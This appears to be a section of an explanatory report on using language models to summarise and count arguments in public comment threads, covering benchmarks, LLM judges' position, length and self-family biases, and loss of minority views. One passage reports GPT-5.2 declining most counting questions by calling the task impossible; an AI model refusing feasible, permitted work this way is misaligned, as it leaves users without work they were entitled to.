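Wrong assignments tend to shrink large groups and inflate small ones. Suppose a program finds 90% of the comments that make an argument, but also wrongly counts 5% of the comments that do not. For cleaner air, the most common argument, it would on average find 16.2 of the 18 comments and add 1.1 of the other 22, for a total of 17.3, which is 4% too low. For disabled access, the rarest, it would find 3.6 of the 4 comments and add 1.8 of the other 36, for a total of 5.4, which is 35% too high.

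Errors can also cancel out in the totals. If a program files three comments on disabled access under lost trade, and three on lost trade under disabled access, both totals are right but six comments are in the wrong group. Correct totals are therefore weak evidence that the program has grouped the comments correctly.

One way to measure the error in a set of counts is to add up the absolute differences between the reported and true counts, halve the sum and divide by the number of comments. If three of the four comments on disabled access are wrongly counted under lost trade, the reported counts are 18, 13, 6 and 1 instead of 18, 10, 6 and 4, and the error is 3 ÷ 38, or 8%. Disabled access has lost three quarters of its comments despite this small overall error, so the error for each key point should appear next to the overall figure.

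Comments that a program leaves unassigned cause a different problem, because they are rarely a random sample. People who object on behalf of shops will probably use the word "shops" or "trade", while people affected by a loss of access may tell a story about a parent or a hospital appointment. A program that matches plain statements but misses stories would report nearly all the objections about trade and perhaps half of those about access.

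Leaving comments out can also change the percentages for the remaining arguments. The flawed list above matches 34 of the 40 comments, 18 of them to the cleaner air argument. If a report gives percentages of matched comments, cleaner air gets 53%, and the council reads that most comments mention it, although only 45% of all comments do. A report should state how many comments each percentage is based on and how many were left out.

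### Why the model should not do the adding up

The easiest way to get counts from a language model is to ask it to list the main arguments and say how many people made each. The model then generates the numbers the same way it generates any other word, and it may not have counted anything.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models count what they read. It combined short, easily classified texts, such as positive and negative reviews, into long documents and asked questions such as which class was most common. Numerical answers could earn partial credit, with 0.75 for being off by one and 0.24 for being off by five. At 128,000 tokens, most models scored below 50%. Bertsch and colleagues then wrote the correct class beside each text, so the models only had to count. Scores rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points across four models, so most of the difficulty lay in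 finding and adding up the items.

Another test required models to count things such as the spells cast in transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, in which several people talk over one another for hours. GPT-5 scored about 59 out of 100 on single episodes of roughly 55,000 tokens. These transcripts resemble a comment thread more than the collections of short texts do, though counting spells requires less interpretation than counting objections.

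Newer models have not always done better. On the short texts at 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted 32% and got 52.8% of those right, often describing the task as impossible. For a council, a refusal is better than an invented number. In October 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management*, which tested GPT-5.4, still said that leading models had yet to master the benchmark.

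The number in a model's answer can also depend on numbers in the prompt. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) had models look for language errors in short passages. For one passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported one when the prompt mentioned no number and six when the prompt suggested six, reaching that total by including items such as the spacing around punctuation. For another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors without a hint and two when the prompt suggested two. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported fewer errors than both the hint and the true count. These are single examples from a proofreading task, but someone who asks a model for "the five arguments that at least ten people made" should expect the answer to be pulled somewhat towards five arguments and ten people.

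Counting people is harder still, because the model has to keep track of whom it has already counted. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote 174 questions about the texts from *Oolong*, each with two possible answers. Many required a count of distinct users, for example to decide whether more than 100 people had reported an error. Answering directly from the text, Qwen 3.6 got 28.7% right and Gemma 4 got 43.1%. Nearly half of the texts exceeded the test's length limit and counted as wrong. On those that fitted, the best prompts brought Qwen to 57.4% and Gemma to 79.8%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

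The same models then wrote short programs to do the counting, and on a larger set of 1,200 questions the answers were right every time. Both are fairly small open models, and the programs worked from the dataset's own correct labels, so the result says nothing about whether a model can label comments. It does show that once the labels exist, there is no reason to accept an approximate count. (Song and colleagues' own method keeps a compact running estimate of the number of users, which is useful for millions of records but unnecessary for a thread.)

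A program can keep a record with one row for each argument in each comment. Part of the record for the street thread might look like this:

| Comment | Author | Argument | What the comment does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Person A | Cleaner air | Makes it |
| 9 | Person B | Lost trade | Makes it |
| 17 | Person A | Cleaner air | Makes it |
| 33 | Person B | Lost trade | Withdraws it |

A few lines of code can count from these rows that one person made the cleaner air argument in two comments, and that one person raised the lost trade argument but nobody still holds it. Anyone who doubts a number can read the comments behind it. When someone corrects a row, the code can recalculate every total that depends on it, whereas a model that wrote the totals directly would have to generate them again and may give a different result.

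Labelling the comments remains the weak point. One question in the reading test by Liu and colleagues concerns a comment that proposed paying for a billboard near Apple's headquarters to complain about a redesign. Five of the ten replies endorsed the idea, three opposed it and two talked about something else. To answer correctly, a reader has to recognise a joke as support and a rhetorical question as opposition, which code cannot help with. Correct labels from people raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 63.1% to 81.4%, but the model reached only 70.0% when it had to list the relevant comments, label each one itself and then combine the labels.

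Liu and colleagues also examined 50 of the model's errors on questions where it had been told which part of the thread mattered. They attributed 60% to applying the question's criterion too broadly, too narrowly or otherwise wrongly, and 14% to the rules for counting. Counting caused most of the trouble in *Oolong*, but Bertsch and colleagues had deliberately chosen texts that were easy to label, which comments in a dispute are not. In a thread of several hundred comments, labelling and counting are probably both difficult, and a written record removes only the difficulty of counting.

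Splitting up the work also helps when the text is very long. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 59.2% on a sample of *Oolong* questions when it read everything at once, 71.8% when it worked as a coding agent, and 81.4% when agents could pass parts of the job to other agents. The leading models of December 2026 are newer than any in these tests and may count better, but counting a column of labels with code takes little compute and avoids miscounts.

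### Where does the correct list come from?

All the measures of coverage depend on a correct reference list. Such a list is easy to write for the street thread, because it is short and invented. For real discussions, researchers have used lists written by experts, by annotators who read the comments and by language models. Gurjar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the lists for ArgCMV and found that it mostly missed key points in long comments that made several arguments at once. According to Shi and Cocarascu, nobody corrected the errors found in this check.

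ArgKP21, the dataset behind most published scores, has a different weakness, which is that its key points were written by someone who had not read the arguments. In August 2026, Shi and Cocarascu tested the dataset's labels as if they were another system's output, alongside the output of Qwen3-235B without tuning. Annotators judged the groupings, the key points and the arguments that the dataset leaves unmatched.

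| What the annotators judged | ArgKP21's own labels | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assigned arguments that express the key point's reasoning | 0.683 | 0.857 |
| Quality of the key points, from 1 to 4 | 3.45 | 3.73 |
| Share of key points that express a distinct idea (uniqueness) | 0.525 | 0.952 |
| Share of "unmatched" arguments that really match no key point | 0.336 | – |

Uniqueness is 1 minus redundancy, so nearly half of the reference key points could be removed without losing an idea. The last row covers the 9–10% of arguments labelled in the dataset as fitting none of its key points. Only about a third of those checked actually fitted none. The others belonged under an existing key point, so the dataset's prevalence figures are too low for some arguments.

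These results come from very few annotators. The groupings had only one per topic. On one of the three topics, the dataset's key points got the higher quality rating, 3.86 to 3.57. The check on unmatched arguments covered only one topic, which two annotators split between them. One confirmed 40% of the labels they checked and the other 28%. The difference in uniqueness is so large that a few more annotators would be unlikely to reverse it, but the exact figures could easily change.

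Some of the redundancy is also disputable. An annotator who was told to choose the smallest set that kept every distinct idea reduced five key points in favour of compulsory child vaccination to two, saving lives and preventing suffering. The annotator treated protecting others as part of saving lives. But protecting others is arguably the main reason to make vaccination compulsory rather than just recommend it, since a family that refuses puts other people at risk. A summary that merged the two points would lose that argument.

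A flawed reference list can lower the score of a better answer. Suppose the list with "less pollution" and without disabled access is the reference for the street thread, and a program returns the four correct arguments. With the same similarities as before, its soft precision is 0.85 and its soft recall 0.95. A program that reproduced the flawed list word for word would score 1 on both. Shi and Cocarascu call the general problem a ceiling violation, because other answers can be better than the one with the supposed maximum score. Researchers who choose the system with the highest score may therefore choose the worse one, which Shi and Cocarascu call selection failure.

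Other measures are less affected. The coverage score would be 1 for both lists, because "cleaner air" matches "less pollution". Altemeyer and colleagues count redundancy without using the reference list, so their measure would still penalise the duplicate. But no measure based on this reference would give credit for disabled access. A program that found it would have the same coverage score as one that missed it, even though the test is meant to show whether a program finds it.

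### ArgKP-X, a replacement

Shi and Cocarascu built a new benchmark, ArgKP-X, from the same three topics. They drew five random samples of 30 to 50 arguments for each topic, giving 15 collections, and had Qwen3-235B draft groups and key points for each collection. Annotators removed the arguments that did not share their key point's reasoning, on average about one in five. They then reconsidered 125 arguments that had no group and assigned 100 of them to groups. Shi reviewed the remaining arguments and added a key point if several made the same case and no existing key point covered it. The finished collections average 39 arguments, eight key points and fewer than one unmatched argument.

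Raters compared the new groupings with the old ones on 15 sampled arguments from each collection, without knowing which was which. They preferred the new version all 15 times and gave it 4.80 out of 5 for coverage, compared with 2.60 for the original. Only six of the 15 comparisons had a second rater. No human rated prevalence, so the evidence that the new counts are better comes from two language models, GLM 5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Shi and Cocarascu paid their annotators £9 an hour and about £500 in total, which covers about 55 hours of work for the whole project.

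ArgKP-X is probably a better reference than ArgKP21, because people who had read the arguments checked every group. But it may favour systems that resemble Qwen3-235B, since annotators who start from a draft tend to keep its general structure. The model was told to produce about three to five key points per side, and the final lists average 4.2 for and 4.1 against. It was also told to match each argument to at most one key point, so an argument that gives two reasons is counted under only one of them. Shi and Cocarascu left large-scale testing of existing systems on the new benchmark to future work.

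### Is there one correct level of detail?

If Shi and Cocarascu had asked for eight to ten key points per side, their annotators might have approved those too. The Guardian annotators disagreed about how many groups to make because some saw one argument where others saw several, and both readings can be reasonable.

The measures above do little to show whether an argument was left out or miscounted. A program could describe the street thread with two key points, "The street would be healthier" and "Fewer people could get into town". A lenient judge might accept that these cover all four arguments, which would give a coverage of 1 and a redundancy of 0, the best possible scores. A strict judge would find none of the four and give a coverage of 0, and neither score would show whether the list is useful.

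The right level of detail for a list of arguments depends on what the reader might do with it, and for a particular purpose some levels are clearly wrong. Two arguments that call for different responses should stay separate, even if a broader heading fits both. For example, the council could answer the objection about disabled access with parking bays at the end of the street, but these would do little for the shops. The two broad headings are enough for someone who only wants to know whether the debate was about health or money. Researchers could allow for these different needs by scoring each system against a broad reference list and a narrow one. If a system does well on only one of them, users should know which one before they choose it.

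### Checking a thread that has no reference list

Someone who has just summarised a new thread has no reference list and usually no time to write one. A quicker test is to read some comments at random and look for arguments missing from the summary. Four of the 40 comments about the street mention disabled access. Reading ten comments at random gives a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four, and reading 20 raises it to 95%.

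The test is weaker for rare arguments in long threads. If ten comments in 1,000 make an argument, reading 100 at random gives about a 65% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires reading about 260. Starting with the comments that the program left unassigned is more efficient, because missing arguments are likely to collect there. But the check should also include some assigned comments, because a program may force every comment into a group, and the objections about access may all be under "Shops would lose trade".

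The reader can use the same sample to check the counts. The reader lists the arguments in each comment before looking at the program's record, because seeing the program's answer first makes it easy to agree with. If the reader's list and the program's record often differ on one key point but seldom on another, the ranking of those two points is uncertain, and the summary should give rough figures for them or none.

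## Can a language model grade these summaries?

A person can check one summary by reading a sample of the comments. Researchers who compare 18 models on ten topics have thousands of summaries to score, so they usually use another language model, called an LLM judge. LLM judges produced many of the scores in this report, including those that place BarH with Qwen3-32B ahead of the other key point systems. These scores are useful only if they are similar to the ones people would give.

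Researchers usually measure how closely the judge's scores match people's as a correlation, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. If the scores follow a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.8 puts two randomly chosen summaries in the same order as people do about 80% of the time. This falls to 63% at a correlation of 0.4 and 56% at 0.2, while guessing would give 50%.

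Two studies of argument summaries got very different results. In one, a small, cheap judge reached about 0.8. In the other, no general-purpose model got above 0.4 without examples of human ratings.

### Counting key points against a list

The higher figure comes from Altemeyer and colleagues, who had four experienced annotators assess 126 generated argument summaries. The annotators saw a program's key points next to the reference key points for the same topic and side. They counted how many reference points the program had covered, then how many distinct points its list contained, with half a point for a partial match. GPT-4o-mini did the same two counts, with one worked example in each prompt. The table compares its scores and those of the older measures with the annotators' average scores. Each figure is the best from the settings tried.

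| Automatic measure | Compared with people's scores for | All topics together | Within one topic and side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, counting covered points | Coverage | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Coverage score, with SMatchToPr's matching model | Coverage | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Coverage score, with BarH's matching model | Coverage | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Soft recall | Coverage | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini, counting distinct points | Redundancy | 0.85 | 0.82 |

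Soft recall did even worse with the similarity models its inventors recommended. With BLEURT, its correlation with human coverage scores was 0.03 across all topics, so published comparisons that rely on this version provide little evidence about coverage. The coverage score is better but can depend heavily on its threshold. With SMatchToPr's matching model, the correlation was −0.09 at a threshold of 0.40, 0.54 at 0.75 and 0.24 at 0.90. The correlation varied much less across thresholds with BarH's model.

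The annotators did not fully agree with one another either. The average correlation between two annotators' scores was 0.70 for coverage and 0.72 for redundancy. GPT-4o-mini's correlations are higher partly because they are with the average of all four annotators' scores, and averaging tends to cancel out individual errors. By the usual formula for averaged ratings, a fifth annotator as reliable as the others would correlate with that average at about 0.79 for coverage and 0.81 for redundancy. GPT-4o-mini was therefore about as good as a fifth annotator.

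The test covered only three topics, and the annotators saw no summaries from systems using open models such as Qwen and Llama, which the judge, GPT-4o-mini, later ranked first and last. A person might be more or less generous than GPT-4o-mini in deciding what Llama's terse key points cover. Favouritism towards OpenAI's models does not seem to have decided the ranking, since GPT-4o-mini put Qwen3-32B ahead of GPT-4o.

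A correlation also doesn't reveal a constant error. If a judge always counted one key point too many, its counts would correlate perfectly with people's but overstate every system's coverage. The scores are therefore more trustworthy for comparing two systems than for measuring how much of a debate either one covered.

### Asking people whether a summary represents them

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tests judges on a different question: whether the people with a stake in a debate think a summary is good. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, has ten questions. Five ask whether people are for or against something, such as accepting more refugees, and five are open, such as how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, making 3,000 in all. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B summarised different-sized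 sets of these opinions, three times per set, producing 750 summaries.

Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, six for each. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- **Representativeness:** how far the summary reflects the rater's own view.
- **Informativeness:** how much useful information it gives.
- **Neutrality:** whether it is balanced.
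- **Policy approval:** whether the rater would be happy for policymakers to use it.

Each person also compared the summary with a second one on the same four dimensions.

The developers gave a range of language models the same task, along with each person's written opinion, and asked them to predict that person's answers. Without examples, no model's correlation with the human answers exceeded 0.4 on any dimension. On the ratings, the best correlations were for representativeness and policy approval, at around 0.30 to 0.35. On the comparisons, the models reached about 0.37 for informativeness. In a later experiment, models were first given a few human ratings as examples. With five examples, GPT-5 reached 0.42 for representativeness but only 0.12 for informativeness.

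The developers also trained their own judge, DeliberationJudge, on 80% of the human answers. It is a small model that takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts four scores between 0 and 1. They report an average correlation of about 0.48 with the remaining answers, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although their figures for the four separate dimensions average about 0.45. DeliberationJudge takes 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most language models took more than eight.

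This advantage largely disappears on new subjects. The developers collected opinions and ratings on two more questions, about banning phones in schools and about flexible working. The table shows rank correlations, which compare only the order of the scores.

| Judge | Representativeness | Informativeness | Neutrality | Policy approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliberationJudge, original ten questions | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
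| DeliberationJudge, two new questions | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 with five examples, original questions | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with five examples, original questions | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 trained on the same data, original questions | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 trained on the same data, two new questions | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

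The way the developers split their data may explain part of the drop. Six people rated each summary, and the data was split at random by individual answer, so nearly every summary in the test set had also appeared in training with other people's ratings. DeliberationJudge could have learned which summaries people liked, or how people tend to answer on tariffs, without learning what makes a summary good. A council grading summaries of the street thread would be using it on a new subject, where it has no clear advantage over a general model given a few examples.

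### Why the two results differ

The judges were given different tasks. Altemeyer and colleagues gave their judge two short lists and asked how many items on one appeared on the other. If the reference list for the street thread includes "Disabled drivers would lose access", the judge only has to find an equivalent item on the other list. Readers would agree on the right answer except in borderline cases.

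The task in DeliberationBank is to predict how one particular person would react to a summary. For example, suppose a summary reports that four people were worried about access for disabled drivers. The commenter whose father can't walk from the car park might give it 5 for representativeness because it includes the objection, or 2 because the objection appears last and the father isn't mentioned. Another commenter with the same opinion might choose the other number, and some people never give a 5. A model that receives only the opinion and the summary has no information about these differences between raters.

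The results for the separate dimensions fit this explanation. GPT-5 did best on representativeness, the dimension closest to matching, since a judge can check whether the person's opinion appears in the summary. It did much worse on informativeness, where raters had to decide for themselves what counts as useful.

Random variation in the ratings also limits how closely any model's scores can correlate with them. If independent ratings of the same summary by two people with the same views would correlate at r, even a perfect predictor of the typical rating could reach only √r. The limit is 0.71 if r is 0.5, and 0.55 if r is 0.3. DeliberationBank has only one rating for each combination of summary and opinion, so nobody can calculate its limit. If the limit is near 0.55, DeliberationJudge's 0.48 is close to the best possible score, and the general models' scores are less bad than they look.

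Averaging four annotators' ratings made them easier for GPT-4o-mini to match, but this explains only a small part of the gap with DeliberationBank. Against a single annotator of the same reliability, its 0.77 for coverage would fall to about 0.67. That is still far above any result in DeliberationBank, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference between the tasks.

Weak predictions about individuals can still be good enough to compare summaries. If a judge's errors about the 30 people in the street thread are independent, averaging its 30 predictions cancels out much of the error. But a judge that overrates long summaries will do so for every participant, and averaging only makes its preference for them look more certain.

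### How much to read into the ranking

The developers used DeliberationJudge to rank 18 language models as summarisers. Each model summarised sets of 10 to 300 opinions, three times per set, and the judge scored every summary against every opinion in the set. GPT-5 mini came first with an average score of 0.622, followed by GPT-5 (0.617), Claude Sonnet 4 (0.615) and Claude Opus 4 (0.614). The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, came last with 0.550.

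Converted back to the raters' scale, the scores range from about 3.4 to 4.0, or from just above "neutral" to "slightly good". This could mean that even tiny models summarise opinions acceptably, or that the judge misses much of what separates a good summary from a mediocre one. Some details suggest the second explanation. Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model than Qwen3-30B, scored 0.583, while Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.571. The published margins of error, between 0.003 and 0.006, do not include mistakes by the judge, so small differences are less certain than they appear.

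The main evidence for the ranking is that DeliberationJudge and people put summarisers in a similar order, with an overall rank correlation of 0.70. But that comparison covers only the five models that people had rated, and a random order of five would match that well or better about 12% of the time. The correlation was 1.0 for informativeness and 0.60 for representativeness, which is arguably the dimension that matters most in a consultation. The ranking is reasonable evidence that the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families are better at summarising than the smallest model, but it can't show which of the top four is best.

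Average scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The developers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets. An explanation more favourable to the models is that the first hundred people usually raise most of the common arguments, so later ones give a summary little to add. A level average may also hide what happens to unusual opinions, which the developers studied separately and found less well represented.

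Early versions of the paper reported that the order of the opinions affected the summaries. The later version found no notable effect, as the section on replies and long threads describes, but its introduction still lists "order bias" among the findings. Anyone citing the paper on this point should check which version they have.

### What judges favour

In pairwise grading, a judge sees two texts and chooses the better one. Their order can decide the result. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four open model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, on pairs of answers to 194 general requests, showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the answers changed the verdict in 55.4% of cases overall and 78.8% for Gemma. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict only half the time, so these judges were often choosing by position instead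 of content.

Showing the judge both orders and recording a tie when its verdicts conflict removes this bias, but also discards any real preference the judge had. Position bias is likely to be worst when two summaries are nearly the same. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), which collected more than 94,000 verdicts on pairs of human and machine summaries, found more of it the more alike the two summaries were. If a council tests whether a new prompt is better at keeping points about disabled access in the summary, the two versions may differ by only one sentence, and the verdict could depend on which came first.

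Length is harder to deal with. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes earlier evidence that judges tend to prefer longer text, but a longer summary of a debate often does contain more arguments, so preferring it isn't always a mistake. Comparing summaries of equal length avoids this problem. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of the four judges examined favoured longer answers and the fourth, Skywork, did not. The paper warns that a judge's overall correlation with human preferences can hide such biases.

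Judges may also favour text from their own model family. This is difficult to measure because that family's answers may actually be better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same family. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Yi and 8.4 for Gemma. The simpler method of comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

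Familiarity seems to be one cause. Each token in their own family's answers was about twice as predictable to the judges as in the others', and controlling for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. But not all judges have this bias. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made the same kind of comparison for comments on stories. The Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

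A bias of a few points matters when the systems being compared have similar scores. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise results changed when they replaced a panel balanced across model families with a different mix of judges. All the judges in these two studies are open models, and those Awuni and colleagues tested are at least two generations behind current ones.

Human writing can also be at a disadvantage. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, all but one of the judges preferred machine summaries to human ones more strongly when the two shared fewer words, even when the machine summary came from a small model. A council officer who summarised the street debate in an unusual style might therefore score lower than a model, regardless of what each summary included.

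Asking judges for a score instead of a choice avoids the problem of order but creates others. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had judges rate 1,600 news summaries on five-point scales numbered 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. The numbering alone affected how well the judges' scores matched people's. Judges can also respond to a text's sentiment, according to the research reviewed in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). That could be a problem for summaries of angry threads, where a faithful account will sound more negative than a softened one.

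### Do newer judges do better?

The best recent evidence on summaries comes from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 summarised five kinds of material, including very long documents, science papers and European laws. The same models then graded these summaries alongside ones written by people, but a model's grades for its own summaries did not count. Human raters graded the same kinds of summaries without knowing who had written them.

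The judges mostly agreed with the human raters. People ranked the human-written summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time, and the judges did so 70% to 95% of the time. Both groups found the human summaries more informative and more faithful. The judges rated several models as highly as the human writers, or slightly higher, on coherence and conciseness. People also rated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above the human writers on coherence, so part of the judges' preference may be justified.

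This result contrasts clearly with that of *Blind to the Human Touch*. The judges in the newer test scored content and style separately, which may have kept smooth writing from raising their scores for informativeness. The result also differs from OmniCSEval's, where human summaries scored lowest for faithfulness. The checker there accepted only what was in the transcript, and Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues point out that such checks penalise writers who add background knowledge. Accepting only what is in the source is still the right rule for thread summaries.

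The study shows that newer judges can agree with people, on average, about a large difference, the one between good human summaries and model summaries. It doesn't show how well they distinguish two model summaries of the same debate, which a benchmark usually needs them to do, and none of its material was a discussion thread. The DeliberationBank results are less encouraging. With five examples, GPT-5 predicted representativeness better than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did worse on the other three dimensions. All these judges are older than the leading models of December 2026. Newer ones may be better at matching arguments and less affected by order, but reading more accurately won't help them predict how a particular commenter uses a five-point scale.

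The evidence favours asking a language-model judge narrow questions with answers that a person can check. "Which of these four arguments does the summary contain?" is better than "How good is this summary, from 1 to 5?" because a person can easily see if the judge has ticked an argument, such as disabled access, by mistake. A judge comparing two summaries should see them in both orders and come from a different model family than the models that wrote them. Anyone who wants to know whether participants feel represented should ask some of them, because on a new topic even a judge trained on thousands of people's ratings was a poor substitute.

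## Are minority views lost, and can that be prevented?

A minority view may be one that few people hold. In the street thread, only four of the 30 people raised disabled access. It may also be an unusual reason for a popular position. For example, one of the nine people who want cleaner air might add that exhaust fumes are damaging the stone of the church. Or it may be a view whose holders feel outnumbered, whether or not they are. One of the ten people worried about trade might believe that nearly everyone else wants the street closed, although lost trade is the most common argument in the thread.

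### How a view disappears

Minority views are most at risk of being lost when a program discards small clusters. For example, if a discussion had only four comments on disabled access, a program that required at least five comments per cluster would drop them all.

Clustering usually keeps an unusual reason, but the reason disappears when the model writes one sentence for the whole group. The program would count the comment about the church under "The air would be cleaner". The total would be right, but nobody who read the list would learn about the stone, which might interest the council more than another mention of fumes.

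A short length limit can make a summary omit both. If the council asked for two sentences, a model would probably cover only cleaner air and lost trade.

A list of key points may lose the doubts of people who feel outnumbered. Someone who writes "I may be the only one, but I'm not sure the shops would cope" is making the argument about trade tentatively. A key point is supposed to have a clear stance, so the list keeps the argument and drops the doubt. It may entirely leave out people who are undecided and want to see more evidence first.

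### A test with 1,000 opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* includes a case study of people who believe they hold a minority view and people whose reasoning is unusual. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on the Trump administration's tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States, and treated those who answered yes as a self-described minority.

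The developers looked for unusual opinions using embeddings and a measure called the local outlier factor, which is high when an opinion is more isolated than its 20 nearest neighbours. They compared opinions on tariffs only with others that took the same position (positive, negative or neutral), and grouped opinions on AI into eight topics. In each group, they counted the 10% with the highest scores as unusual.

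Language models then summarised each set of 1,000 opinions. DeliberationJudge, the developers' own scoring model, estimated how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. The table shows how far each group's average score was below everyone else's.

| Group | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described minority | Up to 0.08, depending on the model | About 0.02 |
| Unusual opinions | 0.03 | 0.04 |
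| Randomly chosen opinions | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

The developers repeated the test for unusual opinions on all ten of their questions, using 300 opinions per question. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups, and it was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model.

The people who described themselves as a minority were mostly not the ones who held unusual opinions. Of everyone in at least one of these groups, fewer than 10% were in both. The published figures imply that about 110 of the 1,000 people asked about tariffs described themselves as a minority, and that about 18 of those 110 also held an unusual opinion, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Feeling outnumbered is therefore a poor guide to whether someone's reasoning is unusual.

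The printed examples show why. One self-described minority member was unsure what tariffs would do and wanted more data, as did many others. In the unusual group, one person thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, and another used AI for help with brewing kombucha. A short summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably leave out the comment about kombucha, so some of the gap is a normal result of summarising.

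### How large is a gap of 0.08?

People rated summaries from 1 to 5, and DeliberationJudge's developers extended that scale at both ends to fit in the comparisons between summaries. The extended scale spans eight points, which correspond to DeliberationJudge's range of 0 to 1. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about two thirds of a point on the scale people used, and a gap of 0.03 is about a quarter of a point. In the developers' ranking of 18 models, the best and worst summarisers differed by 0.07 on average over all four dimensions. Compared with that difference, the largest gap is substantial and the others are modest.

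An average can also hide very different outcomes. An average drop of 0.03 in the scores of unusual opinions could mean that every one scored 0.03 lower, which few people would notice. It could also mean that one in ten scored 0.3 lower and the rest were unaffected, in which case some people would find that their view was missing.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the judge. DeliberationJudge's scores correlated with people's own judgements at only about 0.48 overall. The random groups show that group size does not explain the gap, but the judge might still underrate unusual wording. For example, it might not connect a summary's mention of damage to old buildings with the church. The judge could also make the gap look smaller than it is, because an uncertain model tends to predict scores near the average. A better test would be to have people with unusual opinions rate the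 summaries themselves. Until someone does this, the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

### Do programs miss rarely made arguments?

*An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (2024) tested how well ChatGPT, SMatchToPr and IBM's key point service handle arguments that few people make. It used three datasets: ArgKP21; Perspectrum, a collection from debate websites; and about 200 comments from a public consultation on COVID-19 policy. The researchers sorted the key points by how many arguments matched each one, then tested how well the systems matched arguments to the rarest key points, gradually adding more common ones.

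The systems were generally worse at matching the rare key points, and ChatGPT was worse on all three datasets. The main exception was SMatchToPr, for which rarity made almost no difference on Perspectrum, perhaps because it had been trained on other Perspectrum debates. Some of the drop may come from the measure, average precision, which tends to be lower when there are fewer correct matches. The systems also did worse at writing rare key points.

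The rare arguments were not all rewordings of common ones. In the consultation, 64% of the noun phrases in arguments for the less common key points did not appear in arguments for the more common ones, compared with 40% for Perspectrum and 17% for ArgKP21. These percentages are only a rough guide, because a new phrase is not always a new argument and any two halves of a set of 200 comments will differ a good deal. The figure for ArgKP21 is probably low because its makers removed key points that matched few arguments. Published scores on this dataset are therefore weak evidence of whether a system loses rare arguments.

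These results are dated. In 2023, ChatGPT was poor at matching arguments in general, scoring 0.17 out of 1 on ArgKP21 compared with 0.82 for IBM's service, and current models are much better at it. The consultation is still a useful warning, because ChatGPT's key points scored higher when it had seen only the policy proposal than when it had also read the comments. The researchers attributed this to style, since ChatGPT copied the commenters' wording while the reference list used neutral language. Even so, a model can evidently write a high-scoring list without reading the comments, and such a list will contain the arguments anybody would expect.

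*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows which arguments language models are likely to miss. It compares 1,039 short essays that people wrote for debates in the New York Times with essays that five language models wrote on the same questions. Within each debate, 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Kim and colleagues then asked the models for varied answers and pooled the results, which included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that just one person had made. The models had no comments to read, so the study doesn't directly test summarising. But a model that summarised comments by relying on the arguments it would have produced itself would probably miss the same one-off arguments.

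### Letting people object to the draft

Some losses are easy to prevent. A program can list small clusters instead of discarding them, and it can show the damage to the church as a specific reason under "cleaner air". But when space is short, a summary has to leave some views out, and the people who hold them are in a good position to notice.

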